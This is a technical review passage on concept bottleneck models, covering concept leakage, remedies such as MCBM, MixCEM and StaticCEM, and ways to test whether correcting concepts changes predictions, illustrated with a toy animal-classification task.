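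The leaky scalar model shows why both are useful. Its single value for "striped" also reveals whether the animal has scales. The table gives the excess information in that value, in plain bits, for three versions of the task.

| Named concepts | Task | Excess about the task | Excess about the other concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | Name the animal | 1 bit | No other concept |
| Striped and scaly | Say whether it is striped | 0 bits | 1 bit |
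| Striped and scaly | Name the animal | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the first row, the surplus supplies information the list lacks. In the third, the list is complete and the same surplus is redundant, but it can still do harm. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a zebra has scales and a user corrects "scaly". If the label predictor has learned to read scales from the value for "striped", the correction may not change the answer. Measuring only task accuracy would not reveal this problem.

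Parisini and colleagues report that the two scores strongly predict how models behave when users correct concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. In a case study, they examined concept embedding models, which have concepts-task leakage by design because their vectors are meant to supply information that the labels lack. They also found interconcept leakage in these models, which is harder to justify. If the vector for "striped" contains information about another named concept, such as "furry", the model could have represented that information in the vector for "furry" instead.

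The scores for scalars do not apply directly to vectors, so Parisini and colleagues used modified versions for concept embedding models, which makes it risky to compare scores directly between scalar and vector models. If each vector contains the whole latent code in a reversible form, then strictly speaking every vector has the same information about the label and about every concept. An estimate from real data, however, will depend on how easily the estimator can extract that information. A high score shows that a vector contains surplus information, but not that the label predictor uses it.

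### The missing limit in the training objective

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that this surplus arises from a gap in the training objective. The concept loss requires each representation to contain the information in its concept's label, but does not require it to exclude anything else. A representation that encoded the entire image would therefore satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

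They describe the difference with two terms from statistics. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it contains everything needed to predict it, and minimal if it contains nothing more. For a representation Zⱼ that the model computes from the image X, with Cⱼ as the label of concept j, the total information splits into two parts:

I(Zⱼ;X) = I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ).

Ordinary concept training increases the first part but does not constrain the second, the surplus. In the leaky scalar example, each part is 1 bit if only the class varies between photographs.

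Almudévar and colleagues criticise concept embeddings because a vector can take many more distinguishable values than a single number, which tends to increase leakage and may make a concept embedding model less interpretable than a scalar one. They add that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability ultimately depends on the chosen concepts. A different architecture can let more information through, but it can't broaden the concept "striped" to include "scaly".

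How much a representation leaks depends on how it is trained as well as on its size. A short vector trained mostly on concept labels could leak less than a scalar trained mostly on the task. In a concept embedding model, the vectors have a large capacity, and the task loss rewards the model for using it.

### Training a representation to contain only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues' minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM) penalizes information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself. Like the usual model, an MCBM predicts the concept from its representation, but it also predicts the representation from the concept's label, using a component called the representation head. If the label is enough to predict the representation, the representation contains nothing else about the image.

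Training maximises

log-probability of the right answer + β × log-probability of the right concepts − γ × surplus penalty,

where β and γ are weights that the builder sets. The encoder outputs a value for each concept and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty compares the resulting distribution with the one that the representation head predicts from the label. For a yes/no concept, the head predicts a distribution around 3 if the concept is present and around −3 if it is absent. Both distributions have the same spread, so the penalty is half the squared distance between their centres.

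Suppose the toy model outputs 2 for zebras and 4 for garter snakes before adding noise. Both values clearly mean "striped", but the label predictor can use them to tell the two animals apart about 84% of the time. Each value is 1 away from its target of 3, so the penalty is 0.5 for each photograph. If training moves the values to 2.9 and 3.1, the penalty falls to 0.005. The noise then hides most of the difference, and the label predictor can pick the right animal only about 54% of the time. The model still distinguishes striped animals from unstriped ones almost perfectly, because the gap between 3 and −3 is far larger than the noise.

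The penalty also gives corrections a definite meaning. In an MCBM, the user inserts 3 for "yes" or −3 for "no". An ordinary bottleneck whose label predictor uses raw concept scores has no obvious score for a certain "yes", because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score. Users usually insert the 95th percentile of the scores for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no" instead. In the leaky toy model, the highest quarter of the scores all belong to garter snakes, so correcting a zebra's stripes to the 95th percentile makes the model classify it as a garter snake. Correcting a crocodile's stripes to the 5th percentile makes it a bear in the model's prediction.

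The same method works for concepts with more than two values. An MCBM can represent wing colour as one concept, using a short vector with a 3 in the position for the right colour and zeros elsewhere. For a continuous concept such as wing length, the target is 3 times the length. So a vector can be minimal if it has the number of entries needed to express the concept.

In their experiments, Almudévar and colleagues found MCBMs more interpretable and more responsive to corrections than existing alternatives. However, a strong penalty removes useful information along with the harmful kind. In the toy example, a perfectly minimal model can't exceed 50% accuracy if "striped" is the only named concept. Almudévar and colleagues say that concepts usually don't determine the label in real tasks, so builders should expect some loss of accuracy. A weaker penalty keeps more of the information beyond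 the concepts, but makes the representation no longer minimal.

Uncertainty about a concept can also preserve some leakage. Suppose stripes are always obvious on zebras, but the encoder can be only 80% sure of them on garter snakes because the stripes are thin. Under the penalty alone, the best output is the average of the possible targets, weighted by probability, which is 3 for zebras and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.8 for garter snakes. The label predictor could therefore still partly separate the two. Rounding to yes or no, as in the bottleneck of Havasi and colleagues, would remove this difference, but it would also discard the uncertainty, which a user might want to see.

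### When the surplus is corrupted

The surplus causes a further problem when inputs are out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. If an x-ray is noisy, for example, a radiologist may still be able to recognise bone spurs in it and correct the model's mistakes. But the model computed the rest of its representation from the same noisy image, and the radiologist can't correct that part.

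*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* names this problem and tests it by adding noise to images. Once a user had corrected every concept, a plain scalar bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. The design implies this, because each correction inserts a constant, so correcting every concept leaves nothing from the image. A concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on the noisy images even with every concept corrected, although the noise was subtle.

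A two-dimensional map of the bottlenecks for CUB images supports this explanation. The vectors for noisy and clean images formed distinct groups both before the researchers corrected any concepts and after they had corrected all of them. Such maps can distort distances, so the drop in accuracy is the stronger evidence.

In the toy task, suppose noise changes a zebra's active vector from (2, 0) to (1.9, 1.3). A user correctly confirms that the animal is striped, but the selected vector is now closer to the garter snake's vector than to the zebra's, so the model answers incorrectly. More severe noise might produce (0.4, 2.6), which is closest to the crocodile's vector, and the model would then name an unstriped animal even though the user had confirmed the stripes.

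Such an answer is worse than a guess based on stripes alone, which would be right half the time. The researchers turn this comparison into a requirement called bounded intervenability. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that knows only the corrected values, however unfamiliar the input. In the toy task, the minimum accuracy after correcting "striped" is 50%. For birds with all 112 majority-vote concepts corrected, it is 100%, since every species has its own profile.

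A second requirement, completeness-agnosticism, is that accuracy should not depend on which concepts have labels. To meet it with an incomplete list of concepts, a model has to pass extra information from the image to the label predictor, and this information has to remain after a correction. Bounded intervenability, however, requires corrections to bring even an unfamiliar image back to a representation the label predictor can handle, and a model that always keeps the extra information will struggle to do this.

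Shared residuals have the same weakness. Unnamed neurons, the second predictor in a post-hoc model and the side channel of Havasi and colleagues all depend on the image and don't change when a user corrects a concept. But a separate residual is easy to turn off. A builder who suspects that an image is unusual can remove the second predictor or average out the unnamed dimensions. An ordinary concept embedding model doesn't allow this, because each vector mixes the concept with the extra information.

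### Keeping the surplus only when the model is confident

MixCEM, the remedy from the same work, separates the two. Its uncertainty factor relies on the observation that concept predictions were significantly more uncertain for noisy CUB images than for clean ones. The model works in five steps:

1. It learns two global vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". These are the same for every image.
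2. An image network produces a latent code, and two linear layers per concept turn it into two residual vectors, which are specific to the image.
3. The model adds each residual vector to its global vector. A scoring function, with weights shared by all concepts, uses the two sums to compute the probability p that the concept is present.
4. It multiplies the residual vectors by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the uncertainty in bits, and adds them to the global vectors again.
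5. It mixes the two results in proportion to p, as in a concept embedding model, and a linear layer predicts the label from the mixed vectors of all concepts.

After training, Platt scaling adjusts the probabilities to better reflect how often the model is right. Without this step, an overconfident model would keep too much of the residual. A user corrects a concept by setting p to 0 or 1 in the final mixing step, which selects a global vector plus whatever remains of its residual.

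For the toy task, suppose the global vectors for "striped" are (2, 1) for present and (0, 2) for absent. Each lies halfway between the usual vectors of the two animals it could stand for. A clear photograph of a zebra adds an active residual of (0, −1), which encodes the absence of scales. If p is 0.95, the model keeps 71% of the residual, so confirming the stripes gives (2, 0.29), which is closest to the vector for zebras.

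Now suppose noise corrupts the residual to (−3, 3). If p is 0.5, the factor is 0 and the model discards the residual. Correcting "striped" gives (2, 1), which is equally close to zebra and garter snake. The model has lost the information about scales but meets the 50% minimum. If the noise instead leads the model to predict "not striped" with some confidence (p = 0.1), the model keeps 53% of the corrupted residual, so the correction gives about (0.4, 2.6) and the answer is again "crocodile".

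MixCEM protects against unfamiliar images that make the model uncertain, but much less against those that make it confidently wrong. Noise seems to cause uncertainty on CUB, but other changes might not, such as an unfamiliar background that the model associates with one species. The rule can also discard useful information from ordinary images. If a branch hides a bird's wings, the model will be uncertain about their colour and will drop the surplus in the wing-colour vectors, even if that surplus contains accurate information about the beak.

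The researchers compared MixCEM with strong baselines on tasks with complete and incomplete concept labels. They report that it was significantly more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar images, whether or not users corrected its concepts. This suggests that losing the surplus on uncertain concepts does little harm to accuracy in practice, perhaps because vectors for other concepts contain much of the same information. But the gain in robustness does not make the model easier to interpret, because when it confidently predicts "striped" on a familiar image, the concept's vector still carries nearly all of its unnamed surplus.

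### Fixed vectors

A stricter solution is to stop computing a concept's vector from the image. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, does this with vector quantization, which replaces a computed vector with an entry from a small learned list. The resulting model, StaticCEM, learns these entries with guidance from labels for yes/no concepts. The vectors stay fixed when the model processes an image, in both training and use, so every striped animal gets the same vector for "striped".

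If a concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", the choice between them conveys only one yes/no fact. Noise can make the model choose the wrong vector, but a user can fully fix this error by correcting the concept. The researchers report that the design resisted leakage in their experiments.

With fixed vectors, the model loses all information that the concepts don't cover. In the toy task, two fixed vectors for "striped" allow at most 50% accuracy, the same as a single yes/no value. With a linear label predictor, fixed vectors of any length are equivalent to rounded concept values, because each vector adds a constant to each class score, and a yes/no value with a weight and an offset can add the same constants. On real tasks, the loss depends on how incomplete the concept list is. The researchers expect predictions from concepts alone to be less accurate than those of models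 that use the full input.

To close this gap, StaticCEM adds a limited amount of information from the image back to its fixed vectors through a dot-product projection. A dot product reduces two vectors to one number, which is large when they point in similar directions. A zebra and a garter snake could have the same fixed vector for "striped" but different numbers, which the label predictor could use to tell them apart. Using one number leaves less room for extra information than a freely computed vector of 16 numbers, but it doesn't by itself prevent leakage, because a single unrestricted number can still encode the whole class, as the leaky scalar shows.

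Two information-bottleneck terms in training control how much information the model adds, by rewarding a representation for predicting its target and penalising it for keeping other information about the input. The researchers call the extra information that is still allowed "benign leakage", an idea Espinosa Zarlenga also defends. They report that the full model matches or exceeds the best existing methods and keeps most of the benefits of a concept bottleneck. Some of those benefits can be lost because any information added back from the image can again be wrong when the image is unfamiliar.

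### How the remedies compare

The table compares the designs on the toy task, where only "striped" has a name. Each accuracy is the highest possible on familiar photographs once a user has made sure that "striped" is correct.

| Design | Surplus it keeps | What limits the surplus | Best toy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | Whatever helps predict the class | Nothing beyond the size of the vectors | 100% |
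| MCBM with a strong penalty | Almost none | Distance from a target set by the concept label | About 50% |
| MixCEM | Most of it for confident concepts, none at p = 0.5 | Uncertainty about each concept | 100% if confident, 50% at p = 0.5 |
| StaticCEM, fixed vectors only | None | One vector per concept value | 50% |
| StaticCEM with added information | A controlled amount | Information-bottleneck terms | Between 50% and 100% |

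If the concept list is nearly complete, an MCBM or fixed vectors are the better choice, because they remove little that the task needs and make corrections predictable. For an incomplete list, MixCEM is more attractive, especially if users will see noisy images and have time to correct concepts. StaticCEM with added information is meant as a compromise, but the builder has to choose how much information to add for each task.

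None of these limits selects information by its meaning. The MCBM penalty applies equally to scales, which the toy task needs, and to the photograph's background, which it doesn't need. MixCEM keeps or drops both together, depending on its confidence about stripes. An information bottleneck can favour scales because they help predict the class, but it would also favour the background if most zebras in the training photographs stood on grass.

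## Testing whether correcting a concept still changes the answer

A model with a side channel can predict its concepts correctly and still compute its answer without them. The usual test is to correct the concepts a few at a time and see whether the answers improve. Concept embedding models trained with random corrections usually pass this test, but hybrid models with large residuals often fail it. In some models, corrections make the answers worse.

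### Two models that look the same

Suppose two hybrid models for the toy task both predict "striped" correctly on 90% of photographs, and both have a residual that always encodes scales correctly.

In the first model, the residual carries only "scaly". The label predictor has to get information about stripes from the named concept, so it correctly identifies 90% of the animals. When a user corrects "striped", accuracy rises to 100%.

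In the second model, the residual also carries a copy of the model's own estimate of "striped", and the label predictor uses that copy. Correcting the named concept doesn't change the copy, so accuracy stays at 90%.

Before anyone corrects a concept, the two models have the same concept accuracy and give the same answer to every photograph. They differ only in how the label predictor uses its inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee that a model will respond to corrections.

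Correcting a concept leaves most side channels unchanged. In the design from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, a correction updates only the path from concepts to label.

### Drawing an intervention curve

An intervention curve shows task accuracy as the number of corrected concepts grows. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an order for the concepts. Most experiments use a random order, but Almudévar and colleagues also start with the concepts the model is least confident about.
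2. Measure task accuracy on the test images without corrections.
3. Replace the first concept's predicted value with its true label on every image, and measure accuracy again. Continue until all k concepts are correct.
4. Correct mutually exclusive concepts, such as a bird's possible wing colours, together. On CUB, this takes 28 steps.
5. Plot accuracy against the number of corrections, averaged over several training runs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained each design five times in 2022 and corrected the same random concepts in every design, so that no design benefited from a lucky choice.
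6. Repeat the procedure with deliberately wrong values.

The order affects how quickly the curve rises but not where it ends, because the last point always has every concept correct.

Testing wrong values is useful because a curve can be flat even when the model uses its concepts. If both toy models predicted stripes perfectly, correct values would change nothing in either, but wrong values would reduce the first model's accuracy to 0% and leave the second's unchanged. A curve can also be nearly flat because the concepts contain little information about the label. Almudévar and colleagues suggest this is why corrections made only a minor difference on two artificial image datasets.

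*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) adds a test that replaces an image's predicted concepts with those of another, randomly chosen image. In the toy task, the replacement value for "striped" is right half the time, so the first model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, while the second model's stays at 90%.

### Intervenability as a number

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* turns the curve into a single quantity, intervenability. In the notation used here, with g as the concept encoder and f as the label predictor, it is

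average over (x, c, y) of: average over c′ drawn from π of [ L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y) ],

where L is the task loss, c′ is the set of concept values after the user's edits, and π is the intervention strategy, a probability distribution over possible edits. The first loss comes from the ordinary prediction and the second from the prediction after the edits, so a larger number means that corrections help more. In a model with a residual, f also receives the residual, which usually stays the same in both terms.

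If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the strategy always corrects "striped", the first toy model has an intervenability of 0.10 and the second has 0.

The result depends on the strategy. Correcting a random half of the photographs would give the first model only 0.05. Correcting the half on which it is least certain would give 0.10 again if that half contains all its mistakes. The definition allows for this by letting π depend on the image, the predicted concepts and even the true label.

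The choice of loss also matters, because a model can respond to corrections too weakly for the accuracy curve to show it. Suppose a model misreads a zebra as unstriped, and correcting that concept raises the probability of "zebra" from 0.1 to 0.4, leaving "bear" at 0.6. The answer is still wrong, so the accuracy curve is flat, but the logarithmic loss falls from 3.32 to 1.32 bits. If this happens on 10% of photographs and nothing changes on the rest, intervenability is 0.2 bits.

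A high score can also result from low accuracy before any corrections. A version of the first toy model that reads stripes correctly only 60% of the time would gain 40 points from corrections and end at the same 100%. It therefore makes sense to report the accuracy at both ends of the curve as well as the difference.

### The 2022 curves

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted these curves for CUB with all 112 concepts and for CelebA with six. Corrections had little effect on the hybrid CBMs. They were accurate at first, but once users had corrected several concepts, even scalar bottlenecks were more accurate. Using raw concept scores instead of probabilities made no difference. These hybrids, built to match the CEMs in size, had 15 unnamed dimensions for every named concept.

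CEMs improved clearly as users corrected more concepts. RandInt, which makes random corrections during training, made this improvement significantly larger. On CelebA, it allowed CEMs to outperform scalar models when users set a large share of the concepts. The hybrids remained well behind even with RandInt. The ranking was the same with a smaller image network.

The 2022 paper presents corrections as more effective in CEMs than in standard bottlenecks, but its results support this mainly for incomplete concept lists. On CUB, where the list is complete, correct values tended to help jointly and independently trained scalar models more than CEMs. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also finds that a CEM gains less than a plain bottleneck from true concepts on CUB. In the 2022 paper's CelebA tests, independently and sequentially trained scalar models improved only mildly, as expected when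 the list omits two attributes.

The models ranked differently when the corrections were wrong. Scalar models lost accuracy quickly, CEMs tolerated a few errors before declining, and hybrids barely changed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider the CEM's tolerance an advantage, since even experts make mistakes. They suggest that the wrongly selected vector still contains useful information about the task.

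The information that lets a model tolerate a user's mistakes can also counteract the user's correct values. The hybrids were the most tolerant because they hardly used the named concepts. Tolerance of mistakes is therefore reassuring only in a model that also improves when given correct values.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* supports its own design, LDCBM, by testing it with both correct and wrong concept values. On CUB, correct values improve LDCBM nearly as much as they improve a plain bottleneck. Wrong values also hurt LDCBM more, which the paper argues would not happen if just as much information still bypassed the concepts. This is its answer to the possible objection that the gain comes from a larger bottleneck rather than from less information bypassing the concepts. The paper presents the result as evidence of responsiveness, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

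### The 2026 comparison and the size of the residual

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 experiments compare more designs on CUB-Incomplete, which has 22 concepts, and repeat the test with all 112. The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of corrections for models trained without the extra term he proposes.

| Design | 22 concepts | 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM, trained independently | Rises | Rises |
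| CEM with RandInt | Rises | Rises |
| ProbCBM with RandInt | Rises | Rises |
| Hybrid CBM, small residual | Rises | Rises |
| Hybrid CBM, 500 unnamed dimensions | Flat or falling | Rises, but less than the independent CBM |
| Scalar CBM on raw scores, trained jointly | Flat or falling | Rises, but less than the independent CBM |
| CEM without RandInt | Flat or falling | Rises very slightly |

CEMs and small hybrids leak but still improve when their concepts are corrected, so leakage doesn't always prevent a model from responding to corrections. Having a vector for each concept isn't enough to make a model respond, since the CEM trained without RandInt failed on the incomplete concept list. Much of the advantage reported in 2022 therefore seems to come from how CEMs are trained.

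An incomplete set of concepts makes the problem worse, probably because the model then has to rely on its side channel for part of the answer. Once the label predictor relies on that channel, the task loss does little to keep information about the named concepts out of it.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* isolates the effect of residual size by training one design with 20 and with 500 unnamed dimensions on the same 22 concepts. Without extra training for corrections, the small version's accuracy improved as the researchers corrected more concepts, while the large version's hardly changed. Both predicted the concepts about equally well throughout, so the difference must come from how much the corrected values influenced the answer.

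This failure is striking because the design, Res-SCBM, tries to update the residual after a correction. For each image, it predicts how the scores for concepts and unnamed dimensions vary together. When a user corrects one concept, each unnamed dimension moves to

old score + (covariance / variance of the concept's score) × (corrected score − predicted score).

Suppose the model misreads a zebra and gives both "striped" and its copy in the residual a score of −1, where negative means unstriped. The variance is 1, and the user corrects "striped" to 3. If the covariance is 0.8, the copy moves to −1 + 0.8 × 4 = 2.2, so the correction fixes both. If the covariance is 0.1, the copy reaches only −0.6, which still means "unstriped". The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Two scores can rise and fall together across different images but have little covariance within any single image, and then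 the update barely changes the residual.

The residual's size relative to the number of concepts may matter more than its absolute size. The flat hybrids had 15 unnamed dimensions per concept in 2022 and about 23 in the 2026 test with 22 concepts. With 112 concepts, the 500-dimension hybrid had between four and five dimensions per concept and responded partly. The small Res-SCBM had about one. These experiments differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. It may arise because a large residual can spread many partial copies of a concept over its dimensions, which leaves the named value with little weight.

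When correcting concepts doesn't raise accuracy on this task, the model falls well short of what it could reach. A linear classifier given only the true values of the 22 concepts reached 84.9% accuracy, while the best concept model in the Res-SCBM comparison reached 68.2% without corrections.

CUB's majority-vote labels describe the species rather than the photograph, so a person who has only the photograph could not supply all the corrections. CUB curves are good for comparing models, but they probably overstate how much a real user could help.

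### Corrections that make the answer worse

Correcting concepts sometimes makes a model's predictions worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines intervention harm as the average task loss after correcting a set of concepts minus the average loss before. This is the negative of intervenability for a strategy that always corrects that set. The paper distinguishes full harm, after the user has corrected every concept, from partial harm, after only some corrections. Partial harm matters more in practice because few users will check hundreds of concepts.

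Their central example can be adapted to the toy task. Suppose the residual records only whether the model's values for "striped" and "scaly" differ. The label predictor can recover the value for "scaly" by combining the residual with the value for the named concept, "striped". If the model misclassifies a zebra as unstriped, both values are "no", so the residual records "same". The label predictor then infers that the animal has neither stripes nor scales and predicts "bear".

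When the user corrects "striped" to "yes", the residual still records "same", so the label predictor wrongly treats the animal as having scales too and outputs "garter snake". Accuracy stays at 90%, even though the answer changes on every photograph the user corrects.

In the original version, the label is a number, and the omitted property counts b times as much as the named one. If the model predicts the named concept incorrectly with probability p, correcting it raises the average squared error from p to b²p. With p = 0.1 and b = 3, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Verghese and colleagues use this to show that corrections can raise the error without limit, even when the residual contains nearly all the missing information and the named value contributes as much as the true concept would.

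They then looked for harm in trained hybrids. On artificial data with five named concepts, they tested all 32 combinations of corrected concepts and all 120 possible orders of correction. Without extra training terms, 84% of the orders were harmful, counting even very small increases in loss as harm. These models had only five unnamed dimensions, so a small residual doesn't guarantee safe corrections.

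On CUB, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in each set in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. Both full and partial harm were greater for less complete sets. This experiment used attributes marked on individual images, which are noisier than the majority-vote labels, so some corrections may have replaced a good prediction with an annotator's mistake.

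Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction does harm when it creates a combination of values that the label predictor never saw in training. This can happen without a residual if a user corrects one of two related concepts and leaves the other wrong. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* also found that corrections hurt a post-hoc bottleneck on artificial data with missing concepts.

An ordinary intervention curve can hide such cases because it averages over many correction orders. If one order raises accuracy by ten points after the first correction and another lowers it by four, the average still rises by three. Plotting the worst order alongside the average would show the risk to a user who corrects only one or two concepts.

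### What a rising curve does not prove

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* points out that a model can respond strongly to corrections and still take much of its answer from the side channel. It adds that the response also depends on the model's architecture and on whether the corrected values resemble those seen in training.

The first toy model's curve, for example, rises to 100%, but half of the information the model uses is about scales, which a user can neither see nor correct.

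A more troubling model could respond perfectly to every correction but make no use of its named concept the rest of the time. Suppose the residual carries the model's estimates of both stripes and scales, and the label predictor uses the named value only when it is exactly 0 or 1. A user's corrections set it to exactly 0 or 1, but the encoder's own probabilities never quite reach those values. Random corrections during training could in principle teach this behaviour, since they also insert exact zeros and ones.

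The table compares the four toy models. The last column assumes that the borrowed value is an ordinary prediction from another photograph.

| How the label predictor gets "striped" | No correction | Correct value | Wrong value | Value from another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the named concept | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| From a copy in the residual | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| From the named concept, which it also needs to decode "scaly" | 90% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
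| From the copy, unless the named value is exactly 0 or 1 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Correct and wrong values can't distinguish the first model from the fourth. Borrowed values can, because they don't reveal that anyone has intervened.

Side channels can also contribute to the accuracy of models that respond well to corrections on real images. In the Res-SCBM comparison on CUB-Incomplete, the accuracy of a CEM trained with RandInt rose from 64.8% to more than 90% when the researchers corrected all 22 concepts. The linear classifier given the same true values reached only 84.9%. Because the CEM's label predictor was also linear, at least five points of its final accuracy must have come from information in its vectors beyond the 22 labels.

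## Measuring how far predictions depend on the side channel

A model that is more accurate than its concepts allow must be getting information from elsewhere. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures this surplus as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. A side channel is meant to produce a surplus, but in a plain bottleneck a surplus is a sign of leakage. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* finds a surplus on the animal dataset reduced to 9 of its 85 concepts. Even without corrections, both variants of Res-SCBM outperformed a linear classifier given the true values of those nine, although a more flexible classifier might have narrowed the gap.

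The surplus is a lower limit on what the side channel contributes. In the toy task, a fully accurate model has a surplus of 50 points whether its side channel carries only "scaly" or the whole class. To tell these models apart, researchers have to switch off the side channel, scramble it, or look for copies of the concepts inside it.

### Bottleneck mode

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* runs the same trained model in two ways. In default mode, the side channel z depends on the input x as usual. Bottleneck mode replaces p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input:

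p(ȳ|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z) × p(ȳ|c,z),

where ȳ is the answer in bottleneck mode and the sum again runs over all values of c and z. The photograph can now affect the answer only through the concepts.

One way to get p(z) is to average p(z|x) over the training examples. If half of the toy animals have scales, the average gives "scaly" a probability of 0.5 for every photograph. An exact average is harder to compute when the side channel is a vector, because it requires running the label predictor on every vector from the training set. Debot and Marra use the mean vector instead.

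The mean residual can be a value that no photograph produces. Suppose the residual is 1 for scaly animals and −1 for the others, with a mean of 0. A neural label predictor that was never trained on a residual of 0 might predict "bear" even when the concept is "striped". Some of the disagreement between the two modes would then come from the unfamiliar input rather than from reliance on scales.

The alternative is to learn p(z) during training, which can also make bottleneck mode more expressive. In the rule-based CMR, a model with an averaged p(z) still applies one rule at a time, with uncertainty about which one. With a learned p(z), it can apply its whole rulebook and predict "yes" if any rule does. Debot and Marra learned p(z) only for models that they also penalised for relying on the side channel. They used the average for models trained only for accuracy, so the two groups' results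 are not strictly comparable.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes agree:

SIS = average over x of 1[y = ȳ],

where y is the answer in default mode and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It answers the question of how often the prediction would survive the loss of the side channel.

Suppose a toy model makes no mistakes and its residual carries only "scaly". In bottleneck mode, the model assigns garter snake and zebra a probability of 0.5 each when the photograph shows a striped animal. Whichever way it breaks the tie, it matches its default answer on half of the photographs, so the SIS is 0.5. If the residual instead carries both attributes and the label predictor ignores "striped", the model assigns each of the four animals 0.25 in bottleneck mode, and the SIS is 0.25. The information-based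 completeness score is 0.5 for both models, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Debot and Marra add that completeness can be 1 for a model that uses only an unnamed neuron, if that neuron carries no information beyond the concepts. They considered defining bottleneck mode with the network q(z|c), which predicts the side channel from the concepts in the completeness estimate. They rejected this because it would put another uninterpretable network between the concepts and the answer.

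The score also detects the toy model that used its named concept only when the value was exactly 0 or 1, and so passed every correction test. Its ordinary predictions come from the residual, so its SIS is 0.25.

An SIS needs two reference points. The highest possible score depends on the concept list. When both modes agree and the default answer is right, the bottleneck answer is right too, which gives

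SIS ≤ best accuracy from the concepts + error rate in default mode.

A toy model with 100% accuracy therefore can't score above 0.5, and in the idealised CelebA task with six of eight attributes named, a perfect model can't score above 0.25. A low score may be due to a poor list of concepts rather than a model that underuses them.

The baseline for SIS, meaning the score of a model that ignores its concepts, depends on how common each answer is. In bottleneck mode, such a model gives the same answer for every input. If that answer is "young" and the model normally answers "young" for 80% of faces, its SIS is 0.8. Reporting the share of the most common answer next to the score would help readers avoid mistaking a high SIS for reliance on concepts.

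The score also does not measure changes in confidence. If removing the side channel lowers the probability of "young" from 0.99 to 0.51, the prediction is still "young", so the SIS counts no dependence.

### How precise the estimate is

In practice, researchers estimate the SIS by counting agreements on a test set. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent examples is likely to be from the true value:

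P(|estimate − SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

The October 2025 version of the paper gives an example with an estimate of 60% from 1,000 test cases and a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. This interval is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval should run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. With ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.90, which guarantees only about 10% confidence. An interval of two points either way would take about 4,600 cases. The usual normal approximation gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's inequality, but it is still about three points either way.

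The interval applies to one trained model and to new inputs of the same kind as those in the test set. It doesn't cover variation between training runs or photographs that differ systematically from the test set.

### Readable inputs and a readable formula

A high SIS is evidence of representation interpretability (readable inputs), which Debot and Marra distinguish from functional interpretability (a readable formula). A neural network that uses only named concepts has readable inputs but not a readable formula.

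The two can conflict even when the concepts are complete. Suppose the toy model has "striped" and "scaly" as named concepts and must predict whether an animal has exactly one of them (XOR). No linear layer on the two values can compute this. But a side channel can carry two extra dimensions, "striped and not scaly" and "scaly and not striped", which a linear layer only has to add.

The model is then fully accurate and its formula is easy to read, but its answer comes entirely from unnamed dimensions. In bottleneck mode, it gives the same answer for every animal, and its SIS is 0.5.

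A better use of the side channel is possible. With one dimension z for "striped and scaly", the label predictor can compute

striped + scaly − 2z

and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5. If z is always 0 in bottleneck mode, the model wrongly answers "yes" for garter snakes but is right about the other three animals, so the SIS is 0.75. It can't go higher without some loss of accuracy, because a linear layer on the two concepts is right for at most three of the four. A neural label predictor could reach 1 by computing the answer from the concepts alone, but then the formula would be hard to read.

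A low SIS can therefore come from a label predictor that is too simple as well as from a concept list that is too short.

### Models trained only for accuracy

Debot and Marra tested five designs: a hybrid CBM with a neural label predictor, a hybrid CBM with a linear one, concept embedding models, and the rule-based DCR and CMR. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was labelled male, young and attractive, using other attributes as concepts, which are not sufficient for the task. On MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits, using the identity of each digit as the concepts, which are sufficient.

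They rounded all predicted concepts to yes or no. The rounding matters because bottleneck mode doesn't change the concept values, so SIS doesn't detect extra information encoded in them. For example, the leaky scalar model that encoded scales in the value for "striped" has no side channel to switch off, so its SIS would be a perfect 1.

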